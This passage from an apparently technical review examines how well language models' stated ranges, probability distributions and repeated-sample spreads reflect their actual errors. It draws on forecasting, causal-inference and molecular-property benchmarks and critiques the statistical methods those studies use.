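The same paper tested whether a normal distribution fits the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to different correlations, and rejected it in 2,095 of the 2,096 cases. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the test treated each set of probabilities as 1,000 observations. The researchers chose that number, and a larger number makes rejection more likely. A model that gives round values such as 0.6 and 0.7 more probability than values such as 0.63 would also fail the test, even if its probabilities were roughly bell-shaped.

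### Distributions for 178 statistics

*OpenEstimate* asks for averages that a model is unlikely to have memorized, such as the mean weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a given threshold. The researchers generated the 178 statistics by filtering public-health, finance and labour-market data with randomly chosen conditions.

The researchers counted how many true values fell into each quarter of the stated distributions, which amounts to a PIT histogram with four bars. In all three domains, more than 25% of the true values fell in the lowest quarter, so the models tended to overestimate. In finance, the highest quarter also held more than 25%. Each domain has only 43 to 74 statistics, so each share has a standard error of five to seven percentage points.

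They also measured how many standard deviations the true values lay from the stated means. With a reliable normal distribution, 80% of true values lie within 1.28 standard deviations. In finance, even for the best models, it took three standard deviations to cover 80% of true values. If the distributions were normal, their spreads would be less than half the right size. In the labour-market data, the models were underconfident.

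However, standard deviations can be misleading for skewed distributions. A log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 has about 91% of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68% for a normal distribution. A reliable model that stated such distributions would look underconfident in this comparison. The quarter counts avoid this problem because they use each distribution's own quantiles.

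The rank correlation between stated uncertainty and error differed more between domains than between models. Stated uncertainty was a good guide to accuracy in the health data but not consistently in the other two domains. The health data cover 14 kinds of measurement, while the labour-market questions all concern salaries. If the researchers ranked the statistics in their original units, some of the health correlation could come from differences in scale alone. Ranking the statistics separately for each kind of measurement would show whether it does, though each group would be very small.

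Accuracy and calibration changed little whether GPT-4o and o4-mini were asked for parameters, quantiles, or a mean and standard deviation.

### A thousand forecasts of news events

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models to forecast 1,000 numbers from the news, such as the annual shortfall in the world's silver supply. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main setting, a model could search about 320,000 news articles from earlier in 2025 before giving a 90% range and a median.

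No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points for the best model, so the shortfall is too large to be due to chance.

Three of these models widened their ranges as the requested level rose from 80% to 95%, but not enough, so their coverage fell further short at the higher levels. When the prompt named no level, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75.3% to 68.2%.

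Qin and Andriushchenko calculate the interval score from the logarithms of the bounds and the true value so that they can combine questions on different scales. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a high (poor) score and a coverage of 68.0%, from which they conclude that its ranges were wide but still missed some true values. A high score alone doesn't show that ranges are wide, because narrow ranges that miss by a long way can score just as badly.

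One breakdown groups the answers by how many rounds of searching and reasoning the models needed, which is known before the outcome. With all models pooled, coverage fell from about 86% after one round to 65% after five, so the ranges didn't widen enough on the questions that took more searching. Part of the decline could arise because the more overconfident models also search more.

When questions are grouped by the size of the true value, most models' coverage was above 80% for values between 1 and 10 and below 65% for values over 100,000. Grouping by the outcome makes even a reliable forecaster look worse at the extremes, but probably not by that much. Suppose the forecasts vary across questions with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, and the errors are typically a factor of two. A reliable forecaster's 90% ranges would still cover 88% of true values that are 1,000 times the typical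 size. With errors of a factor of ten, they would cover 81%. Grouping by the model's own median would avoid the problem.

### A correlation created by the divisor

Qin and Andriushchenko also plot the width of the ranges against the error and find that the two rise together for every model. They take this as a sign that models adjust their ranges to the difficulty of the question. The quantities they plot are

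$$\frac{u-l}{y} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\left|\frac{1}{2}(l+u)-y\right|}{y}.$$

Dividing errors and widths by the true value $y$ puts visitor counts and percentages on a common scale. But if $y$ is small compared with the estimate, the division enlarges both the error and the width, so the two can be correlated even if the model's widths don't predict its errors.

Dividing widths and errors by the true value can make them correlate even when the widths are useless as a guide to the errors. Suppose a model's estimates are typically off by a factor of about 1.65 in either direction (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm). It centres each range on its estimate and sets the width to a random fraction of the estimate, with the same variability of 0.5. After division by the true value, width and error have a correlation of 0.50. The mean relative error is 38% in the fifth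 of questions with the smallest relative widths, 30% in the middle fifth and 80% in the fifth with the largest. If the width were always the same fraction of the estimate, the correlation would be 0.75.

Measuring the error from the midpoint adds to the problem. Suppose a model's median and the true value are both 316. If the range runs from 290 to 345, the midpoint is off by 0.5% and the relative width is 17%. If the range runs from 100 to 1,000, the midpoint is 550, which is off by 74%, and the relative width is 285%. Wide ranges for positive quantities are often lopsided like this, so their midpoints can be far from the model's best estimate. The benchmark's prompt asks for a median, and it would have been better to measure the error from that.

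A cleaner analysis would measure width as the logarithm of $u/l$ and error as the logarithm of the ratio of the median to the true value, so that the true value appears only in the error. In the example with random widths, the correlation would then be zero. The tester could group the questions by log width, compare the root-mean-square error with the spread in each group, and check whether width predicts error better than the topic, the size of the median or the number of searches. Quantities that can be zero or negative need a different scale, such as the typical year-to-year change, which the tester should fix before the outcome is known.

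The published plot is consistent with ranges that adapt to difficulty, but it can't establish that they do. It also can't show which models adapt better, because the artificial part of the correlation depends on each model's accuracy and on how much its widths vary. The plot is more informative about the size of the ranges, because the divisor cancels when the tester compares error and width on the same question. The truth lies inside a range exactly when the midpoint error is at most half the width, so this comparison gives the same information as the coverage.

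Scale also complicates the results in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote, 2026). Eight models gave ranges for the performance of four algorithms that infer causal networks from data. As the networks in the researchers' own test data grew from 12 to 60 variables, the average width of the ranges rose from 2.55 to 18.08, while coverage fell from 20.3% to 6.2%. One of the four performance measures counts wrong connections, so it can be far higher for a large network, while the other three always lie between 0 and 1. The growing width may therefore reflect the scale of that one measure more than any sensitivity to difficulty.

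Overall coverage in that study was 15.9%, compared with 36.5% for random ranges. The comparison is too harsh because coverage, unlike an interval score, doesn't penalize wide ranges. Two points chosen at random between 0 and 1 are on average a third of the scale apart, so random ranges cover many true values simply by being wide.

### Intervals that a model computes from data

A model with access to data and code can calculate a range instead of guessing one. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a story, a data table and tools for running code. Many tasks ask for the effect of one variable on another with a 95% interval. *CausalDS* generates its data from a known causal model, so the answer key has no errors. Some tasks give only noisy measurements of important variables.

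Coverage of the intervals for average treatment effects was below 95% for every model, on both a realistic exam and a harder one. But each run of the realistic exam has only seven of these intervals, and the harder one has 34. A reliable model would miss at least one of seven about 30% of the time.

Leban and colleagues pooled 2,231 intervals for several kinds of effect, from all 12 models and three runs of each exam. Only 39% contained the true effect. The pool is less informative than its size suggests because it averages just 62 intervals per model and run, and the models answered the same tasks. On one task, the eight leading models all missed the true effect in all three runs.

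The table shows how 1,358 intervals missed the true value. The last column gives the factor by which the median interval in each group would need to widen, around the same centre, to contain the true value.

| Type of miss | Share of misses | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|
| Centred but too narrow | 72% | 2.7 |
| Estimate too far off | 27% | 7.1 |

Some of the "centred" misses, which the paper describes as correct estimates with too much confidence, are poor estimates. In the task that all eight leading models failed, the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017 with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate missed 86% of the effect, but the paper gives a relative error of about 0.09, well within its limit of 0.25. The benchmark's formula adds 1 to the denominator, which makes errors on small effects look minor.

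The intervals' coverage fell from 79% with clean data to 29% with the noisiest measurements. The intervals were wider in the noisiest tasks, so the models responded to the noise, but not enough. This evidence is more convincing than the plot of news forecasts because the researchers set the noise level before anyone knew the errors. It shows that interval widths are in roughly the right order across noise levels, but not that the widest intervals within a level belong to the worst estimates.

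Leban and colleagues compare interval widths within each noise level. With the noisiest measurements, the median width was 0.165 for intervals that contained the truth and 0.098 for those that missed. This difference doesn't show that the widths were informative, because a wide interval is more likely to contain the truth even if the model chose its width at random. Pooling all the levels would nearly hide the difference, because noisy tasks have both wider intervals and more misses.

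Leading models may fail the data analysis because they state a sampling error where the user needs the total uncertainty, as GPT-4o may do with its habitual 0.1. In 95% of their failures, the script used a standard formula for sampling error or a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on randomly resampled data. Both measure how much the estimate would change with another sample, but neither includes doubt about the method itself, such as how to correct for noisy measurements. In one task with a true effect of 0.42, different reasonable corrections gave effects between 0.11 and 0.82, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs.

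### Correcting ranges after the fact

If a tester has questions with known answers, the errors on these can be used to correct later ranges. *LLMs are Overconfident* applies a method called split conformal prediction. For each of $n$ calibration questions, it measures how far the truth lies outside the range:

$$s_i = \max\{l_i - y_i,\; y_i - u_i\}.$$

A negative value means the true answer is inside the range. The method sorts these values and takes the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, called $q$. Every new range becomes $[l-q,\,u+q]$. With 500 calibration questions, a 90% range uses the 451st value and a 99% range uses the 496th, so the 99% correction depends on a handful of extreme misses. If $q$ is 1 in FermiEval, where the bounds are powers of ten, each range extends by a factor of ten in both directions.

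If the calibration questions and new questions are exchangeable, coverage will be at least $1-\alpha$ on average, however poor the original ranges were. The guarantee doesn't apply if, for example, the calibration questions are estimation puzzles and the new ones ask about museum attendance. In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to every requested level and lowered the average interval score by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. The gain is largest at 99% partly because the penalty for a miss is ten times as large there as at 90%.

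The correction changes a range of width $w$ to one of width $w+2q$, so the order of the ranges by width stays the same. The centres don't move either. The correlation between width and error and the sparsification curve therefore stay exactly the same, so the correction doesn't help a user decide which answers to check first.

Another correction multiplies every width by the same factor. This also preserves the order, but the two corrections differ in how they treat easy and hard questions. In the earlier example, half the questions have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and half have errors with a standard deviation of 3. One model gives 90% ranges that are half the right width on every question. Another uses the same two widths but assigns them by coin toss. The table shows the average interval score after each correction brings overall coverage to 90%.

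| | Informative widths | Random widths |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges as stated | 12.5 | 16.2 |
| Same constant added to all | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| All multiplied by the same factor | 8.3 | 13.7 |
| One width for every question | 10.5 | 10.5 |

For the informative model, multiplying the stated widths by two is exactly right and gives 90% coverage on both kinds of question. Adding a constant gives 98% on the easy questions and 82% on the hard ones. For the random model, the differences between stated widths are meaningless. Multiplying enlarges them, while adding a constant makes them smaller relative to the total width. The method in the last row doesn't use the stated widths, so if a corrected range scores no better than that method, the stated widths haven't improved it.

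A tester who doesn't know which case applies can fit both corrections at once by replacing each half-width $h$ with $a + bh$ and choosing $a$ and $b$ to minimize the interval score on the calibration questions. For ranges, this is the equivalent of regressing squared error on variance. The fit would give $a=0$ and $b=2$ for the informative model, and $b=0$ for the random one. When the questions cover different kinds of quantities, all of these corrections should use logarithms or another common scale, since adding 10,000 to a range makes sense for visitors but not for interest rates.

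Conditional corrections calculate a separate $q$ for each group of questions, such as each topic or each level of measurement noise. They can bring coverage to the requested level in each group. They can also change the order of widths between groups, but not within a group. Each group needs at least nine calibration questions for a 90% range and 99 for a 99% range. Even with 50 questions, the coverage of a 90% range typically varies by about four percentage points from one calibration set to another.

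Gong and Castro Fernandez apply a single correction to whole distributions. They discard GPT-4o's stated standard deviations, take the probabilities it assigns to different correlations, and smooth them with a normal distribution. They chose its standard deviation, 0.4, using 300 other pairs of variables. The resulting 95% ranges contained the true correlation 89.2% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the stated distributions.

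Blurring adds the same variance, 0.16, to every question (apart from the cut-off at −1 and 1). It raises a standard deviation of 0.1 in the model's own probabilities to 0.41, and one of 0.2 to 0.45, so most of the differences in uncertainty between questions disappear. A uniform distribution between −1 and 1 had an even higher coverage, 92.3%. The improvement over that uniform distribution comes mainly from better central estimates, with a mean absolute error of 0.26 instead of 0.51.

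### Training on interval scores

These corrections adjust two questions in the same way if both supply the same inputs to the correction, even when the model knows one answer better than the other. Training could in principle teach the model to distinguish them. Qin and Andriushchenko propose using the logarithmic interval score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes answers with better rewards more likely. Because the score is proper, training can improve the central estimates and which questions get wider intervals, as well as the average width.

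But a rising reward would not show which of these has improved. At the 90% level, the penalty on the logarithmic score is 46 points for missing by a factor of ten, but only 0.7 for doubling the ratio of upper to lower bound. An overconfident model can therefore improve its score greatly by widening all its ranges. In the example above, adding a constant gives the informative model about five-sixths of the possible improvement without changing the order. To find out whether training has taught a model to recognize its doubtful answers, a tester would have to apply the best simple correction to the ranges from before training, then compare these corrected ranges with the trained model's ranges on new questions.

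## Repeated answers as an ensemble

A user who doesn't trust the range a model states can ask the question several times and measure how much the answers differ. The formulas for the spread-skill ratio and the rank histogram then apply without change. But weather forecasters build an ensemble by varying what they are unsure about, while a language model's answers usually differ because the software picks each word partly at random.

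### What varies between the answers

Weather forecasters vary the starting state of the atmosphere, and some also perturb the forecasting model. If these perturbations are as large as the real uncertainties, exchangeability has a physical basis. When forecasters leave out a source of error, the spread is too small, as it is in the first days of Xaurora's forecasts.

There are four common ways to get different answers from language models.

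| What changes | Errors that the spread can show | Errors that stay shared |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Hesitation between answers that the model already gives some probability | Anything the model learned wrongly |
| Wording of the prompt | Sensitivity to phrasing | Anything the model learned wrongly |
| Random seed of the training run | Accidents of one training run | Gaps in the training data, limits of the model's size and design |
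| The model itself | Differences in data, design and training | Mistakes in sources that all developers use |

The first method is the cheapest and most common. At each step the model gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a score $z_i$, and the software draws one with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

When the temperature setting $T$ is 1, the software uses the probabilities the model learned. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, so near 0 all five museum answers would be the same, however poor the model's information. The correct answer doesn't depend on the temperature, so at most one temperature can give the right spread.

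Rewording the prompt can greatly change a model's answers. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found more than 50% inconsistency between prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a test of medical questions. That variation measures sensitivity to wording, which may be smaller than the model's error.

These procedures don't guarantee that the truth behaves like one more sampled answer, but the first stage of training makes this more likely. It rewards a model for matching the probability it gives each continuation of a text to how often that continuation occurs. If texts usually state the correct attendance, a sampled figure and the true one could be two draws from the same distribution. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have had only this first stage, are well calibrated on the meaning of their sampled answers to open-ended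 questions. If 70% of a model's samples agree on an answer, that answer should be right about 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and step-by-step reasoning can each damage this calibration, and most chat products use both.

### Errors that all the answers share

Suppose a model's answers to a question are $x_i = y + c + e_i$. The shared error $c$ is the same in every answer and has variance $w$ across questions. The individual errors $e_i$ are independent of each other and of $c$, and have variance $v$. The average variance of the answers to a question is $v$, and the expected squared error of their mean is $w + v/n$. The spread-skill ratio, corrected for ensemble size, is therefore

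$$\text{SSR} = \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{w+v/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n+1)\,v}{n\,w+v}}.$$

With a shared error variance of 9, an individual variance of 1 and ten answers, this is $\sqrt{11/91}$, or 0.35. More answers don't help.

| Answers per question | Error expected from the spread | Actual error (root mean square) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 3.08 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.03 | 0.36 |
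| 10 | 1.05 | 3.02 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

Averaging the answers removes their individual errors but not the error they share. The standard error of the mean, $\sqrt{v/n}$, understates the actual error even more. With ten answers it is 0.32, about a tenth of the actual error, and with 100 answers it is 0.10, a thirtieth. The rank histogram would be strongly U-shaped, with the truth outside the range of the ten answers about 61% of the time instead of 18%.

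Even a reliable ensemble has shared error. The ratio is exactly 1 when $w = v$, because in a reliable ensemble the truth lies as far from the centre of the distribution as a typical member does, and that distance is an error all the members share. Ten answers with no shared error would have a ratio of 3.3, and their spread would be far too large. The problem with repeated answers is that $v$ depends on how the user samples, $w$ depends on what the model has learned, and nothing makes them equal.

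### Tuning the temperature

A developer with an answer key can raise the temperature until the spread-skill ratio is 1. In the example, this raises the variance of individual answers from 1 to 9. The mean of ten answers then becomes slightly less accurate, with its squared error rising from 9.1 to 9.9.

Now suppose the shared error has a variance of 1 on half the questions and 17 on the other half, which still averages 9. The individual variance is the same on both halves.

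| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Spread on every question | 1 | 3 |
| Error, questions with small shared error | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| Error, questions with large shared error | 4.14 | 4.23 |
| Spread-skill ratio, all questions | 0.35 | 1 |

After tuning, the model passes the basic test but is no more useful than the constant forecaster in the earlier examples for deciding which answers to check.

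If a model's answers to each question are normally distributed and temperature acts on whole answers, a temperature of $T$ multiplies every variance by $T$ and doesn't change how the questions rank by spread. In practice, temperature acts on each token. A random change to the first digit can turn 420,000 into 920,000, while a change to the last digit hardly matters, so a higher temperature can produce extreme outliers before it spreads out the rest of the answers.

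With text answers, changing the temperature can also change which question looks safer. Suppose a model gives two candidate answers to one question, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. On a second question, it gives one candidate 94% and thirty others 0.2% each. The second question looks safer at first, but at a temperature of 2 the leading candidates have 67% and 42%, and the first question looks safer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that optimizing a single temperature improved both calibration and discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The tuned temperature can only make better use of differences between questions that the model's probabilities already contain.

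It may also work less well on hard questions. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) measured the entropy, or spread, of the next-token probabilities as the model Qwen3-4B solved problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. On easy and medium problems, entropy rose much faster with temperature in wrong solutions than in correct ones. On hard problems, correct solutions did not necessarily have low entropy.

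### Visible and invisible uncertainty

Training several models from different random seeds comes closer to a weather ensemble, because it samples one real source of error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of the total error such an ensemble reveals. They worked with the loss in predicting the next token, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually follows. Part of this loss, $E$, is irreducible because text is not fully predictable. If $\bar{L}$ is the average loss of the members and $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction, the rest splits into two parts:

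$$\bar{L} - E = \underbrace{(\bar{L} - L_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{pool}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

The visible part is their measure of spread. They prefer to pool predictions by averaging the logarithms of the members' probabilities, which makes the visible part depend only on how much the members' predictions differ. The invisible part includes the errors that all members share. Squared error splits similarly. In the shared-error example, each answer has an expected squared error of 10, of which 1 is visible (after correction for ensemble size) and 9 invisible, so the visible share is 10%.

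The shares in real models are similar. In the Delphi family, with three training runs at each size, the visible share rose from 9.3% at 447 million parameters to 14.4% at 9.7 billion. These figures assume that $E$ equals the lowest loss any tested model achieved. With the lowest value of $E$ the researchers considered plausible, the shares would be 7.6% and 8.7%. If the true probabilities behaved like those of one more model, the visible share would be roughly half, so even the larger figures imply a spread far too small for the error.

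The visible part shrinks slowly as models grow. Across five series of public models, the spread was proportional to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ is between 0.12 and 0.20. The exponent for the invisible part was between 0.24 and 0.33. A model ten times as large would therefore have 24% to 37% less spread and 42% to 53% less invisible loss. In the team's own small character-level models, the exponents were 0.08 for the spread and 0.17 for the invisible part. Disagreement should therefore reveal a larger share of the error in larger models, but this depends on the unknown $E$. If $E$ were zero, the visible share would fall with size in all four public families the team checked.

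Members that share part of their training disagree less. The researchers branched pairs of character-level models from a common parent after a fraction $b/T$ of training, where $T$ here is the total amount of training, and fitted the share of spread lost as

$$1 - R \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread that independent runs would have. Branching with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%, though this figure is an extrapolation. LoRA, which uses less compute because it freezes the parent and trains only small add-on modules, reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four.

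Forcing the members to disagree didn't solve the problem. Rewarding one member of a pair for differing from the other raised the spread to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous size, but it also made the members' own predictions worse. The increase in their loss cancelled 93% to 106% of the added spread. Raising the temperature in the numerical example similarly adds disagreement by adding error.

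The spread still gave some indication of which predictions were poor. The team estimated the reducible loss in each context by comparing the members with a stronger reference model, then tested how well the spread predicted it. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in this loss explained, for the spread and for a single model's entropy, using the largest ensembles in each public family.

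| Model family | Spread between models | Entropy of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 |

For the character-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. The reference is another language model, so the estimated loss leaves out any mistake that the reference and the ensemble share, and the test does not penalize a spread that fails to reveal it.

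These results concern disagreement between different models' probabilities for the next token in a text, not variation among answers to a question. Five answers sampled from one model come from a single set of probabilities, so this kind of spread is zero even if the answers range from 200,000 to 900,000. The width of a well-calibrated model's own distribution can also reflect errors that don't appear as disagreement within the ensemble. The low visible shares are therefore a reason for caution about ensembles of similar models, but they don't show that sampled answers must be under-dispersed by the same amount.

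### Disagreement between models from different developers

Models from different developers share less of their training, but their disagreement can have causes unrelated to error. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) gave seven models 1,946 transcripts of question-and-answer sessions between company managers and analysts. Each model scored every transcript on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, at temperature 0. The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment and 0.23 for the measure with the most explicit rule, the proportion of words that refer to specific things such as names, dates and amounts.

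The variation in scores has three sources of nearly equal size. Differences between transcripts account for 34%, counting only the differences that the models agree on. Another 33% comes from some models scoring consistently higher or lower than others, and 32% comes from models reacting differently to particular transcripts. About half of the variance between models on a given transcript is therefore a constant offset, which increases the spread on every transcript without indicating which ones are hard to score. Testers who want to use the disagreement should first subtract each model's average score for the measure.

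Boustanifar and Mansouri also found no significant relationship between disagreement among the models and later disagreement among analysts, errors in the analysts' forecasts, or unsettled trading in the company's shares. This falls short of a spread-skill test, which would compare the models' disagreement with errors in their sentiment scores. The study has no true scores from which to calculate those errors. The result still counts against the idea that models disagree mainly where the text is ambiguous.

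Averaging all seven models gave a stable ranking of transcripts on 10 of the 13 measures but stable score levels on only five. A stable average can still be wrong, because if all seven models misread a transcript in the same way, the analysis counts their shared mistake as agreement.

### Matching the model's samples or matching the truth

A test of repeated answers can compare the distribution a model should produce, the distribution it does produce, and the true values. Confusing these can make a method look better than it is.

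*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two. In each of its 448 problems, a model must give one random draw from a distribution that the prompt names or implies, such as a Poisson distribution with mean 18. The study compared 100 answers to each problem with 10,000 correct draws, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A model failed a problem only if the *p*-value was below 0.0001. An ordinary random number generator passed every problem.

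The best model, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed 33%. GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 5%, although Sonnet passed 98% when the test used just two answers per problem. On the text and code problems, Nemotron's pass rate rose from 5% at a temperature of 0.1 to about 40% at 1.2. But for the weaker OLMo-3 7B, higher temperatures seemed mainly to produce more impossible values. Reasoning before answering raised Nemotron's pass rate by only one percentage point.

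The effect of instruction tuning is less clear than the paper suggests. The text describes a modest gain, but in the tables the base version of Llama-3.2-1B has a pass rate of 11% on the text and code problems, and the tuned version has a pass rate of 3%.

In the cases examined for Llama-3.2-1B, the answers closely followed the probabilities the model gave to each number, so these failures came from wrong probabilities rather than unlucky sampling. Even if a model can describe the right distribution, the spread of its repeated answers may not reflect it.

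Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, replace repeated sampling with predictions from a model's internal activations. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and recorded its activations just before it wrote the next one. They then trained small networks, called probes, to use these activations to predict the quantiles of 100 numbers sampled from the model. On artificial series, the probes' 90% ranges contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the samples. On real series, coverage was 88.5% when the probe had trained on similar data, 82.1% on unfamiliar data sets, and 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial series.

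All of these figures measure coverage of the model's own samples. A probe that predicted those samples perfectly would also reproduce any overconfidence in the model. In the shared-error example, a 90% range for the model's answers would contain 90% of new answers but only 42% of the true values. Piskorz and colleagues also compared the probe's central estimates with the true next values. The estimates were about as accurate as the mean of 20 to 25 samples, so the probe saves computation. This comparison doesn't test whether the probe's ranges cover the true values.

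### Semantic entropy for text answers

Text answers have no standard deviation, and counting different strings exaggerates the disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this, and Farquhar and colleagues applied it to the detection of hallucinations in 2024. The method groups answers that mean the same thing, which it takes to be the case when a language model judges that each answer implies the other. If a group $C_m$ contains a share $p_m$ of the $n$ answers, the simplest version is

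$$H = -\sum_m p_m \ln p_m, \qquad p_m = \frac{|C_m|}{n}.$$

Suppose a user asks a model five times who designed a museum. Four answers name Frank Gehry in different words and one names Zaha Hadid. The entropy is $\ln 5$, or 1.61, if each distinct string counts as a separate answer, and 0.50 if answers with the same meaning are grouped. If all five name Gehry but the architect was Hadid, the grouped entropy is 0, so it doesn't detect an error that all the answers share. The same is true of spread in numerical answers.

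Entropy is also a poor substitute for the standard deviation of numerical answers. Five estimates of 400,000, 401,000, 402,000, 403,000 and 404,000 have the highest possible entropy, though they nearly agree.

*Diversity Measures* (Ngu, Lee and Shakarian, 2023), an early test of plain answer entropy, asked GPT-3.5 the same questions repeatedly at five temperatures. At a temperature of 0.7, entropy explained 97% of the variation in the failure rate on mathematical word problems and 81% on common-sense questions. But each point in the plots averages at least 100 questions and shares some of them with neighbouring points, which removes most of the randomness in individual cases.

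In their second, more informative experiment, they tried 20 prompts on each question and kept the answer from the prompt with the lowest entropy. On the word problems, this lowered the failure rate by 17 percentage points compared with the average prompt. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, every prompt failed more than half the time, and the same method raised the failure rate by one point. Agreement suggests a right answer only on tasks where the model's consistent answers are usually right.

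Grouping by meaning doesn't always improve on simple counting. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 measures of disagreement on 14 sets of student answers, which 14 models graded five times each. At separating right grades from wrong ones, entropy of the grades had the best average rank, 4.7, and semantic entropy had the worst, 9.9. They also ranked first and last when the measures were compared with the size of the grading error. The study applied semantic entropy to the models' written explanations, and explanations of the same student's work tend to be similar whatever grade they support.

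Two other studies from 2026 point to shared error as the main limit. Ganesh and Shokri conclude that hallucination detection methods measure consistency, not correctness. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models apply the same concept across related prompts. In its medical case study, more consistent models were more prone to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores. This comparison is between models, not between questions for one model, but it means that users can't assume the model with the most consistent answers is the safest.

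## Stated uncertainty and repeat spread compared on molecules

In the molecular study by Busch and colleagues, seven language models made each prediction three times and stated a standard deviation each time, so stated uncertainty and repeat spread can be compared on the same questions. The study also includes one dataset that most of the models have memorized.

### The task and the data

Each question gives the model a molecule as a line of text, along with 30 to 1,000 example molecules and their measured values. The model must predict the missing value and state its "1-sigma uncertainty". The prompt defines this as one standard deviation, meaning the measured value should fall within that distance of the prediction about 68% of the time. The researchers averaged the predictions and the stated standard deviations over the three calls.

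| Dataset | Property (logarithm to base 10) | Most examples given | Models flagged for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity | How a compound divides between octanol and water | 1,000 | 0 of 7 |
| BACE | Potency against the enzyme BACE-1 | 1,000 | 0 of 7 |
| Antiviral | Potency against a coronavirus enzyme | 844 | 0 of 7 |
| ESOL | Solubility in water | 976 | 6 of 7 |

Each dataset has 150 test molecules. The seven models are Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. There are six context sizes (numbers of examples), and each combination of model and context size is a "cell". Each dataset therefore has 42 cells, and the three clean datasets have 126 in total.

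Busch and colleagues also trained eight classical methods on the same examples. These include TabPFN, a neural network for tables that its developers trained on artificial tasks, and a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar molecules. The spreads are not all on the same scale. For two ensembles of neural networks, the errors were between 4 and 32 times the spread, so the study compares methods only by how well their spreads rank the errors.

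### Screening for memorized values

*Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the screen behind the last column of the table. A model receives a molecule, the name of the dataset and the property, but no examples, and has to give the published value to three significant figures. Knowledge of chemistry may be enough for the first figure, but the third usually lies within the measurement noise. The researchers therefore calculate the share of answers with a correct first figure that also have a correct second, and the share of those that also have a correct third. They flag the model if either share is significantly higher than guessing from the distribution of published values could achieve, which is about 9.5% for evenly distributed values.

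On ESOL, Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37% of the values to three figures. GLM 5.3 Flash, the only model not flagged on this dataset, reproduced 2.7%. For the other three datasets, the researchers also excluded any test molecule that appeared in one of seven public collections of training text.

These checks can miss recall. The screening study tested 22 models on 12 datasets, and a higher reasoning setting raised the number of flagged model-dataset pairs from 47 to 89 out of 264. Public text collections are only a rough guide to what companies train on, and a model may have memorized a value approximately without reproducing its digits.

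### How well the stated deviations rank the errors

On the clean datasets, the rank correlation between stated deviation and absolute error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and at most 0.46. It showed no clear trend as the number of examples grew. With 150 molecules, a single correlation is uncertain by about ±0.15.

Busch and colleagues conclude that the classical methods rank their errors about equally well, but this varies by dataset. The table compares TabPFN with Sonnet 5.5, the most accurate language model with 30 examples. The last row uses only the 75 molecules with the smallest spreads.

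| Sonnet 5.5 minus TabPFN, 30 examples | Lipophilicity | BACE | Antiviral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, all molecules | −0.50 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| Rank correlation of spread and error | +0.26 | −0.02* | −0.12 |
| Root-mean-square error, most certain half | −0.63 | −0.17 | −0.08* |

*The 95% interval includes zero. The intervals do not allow for the number of comparisons.

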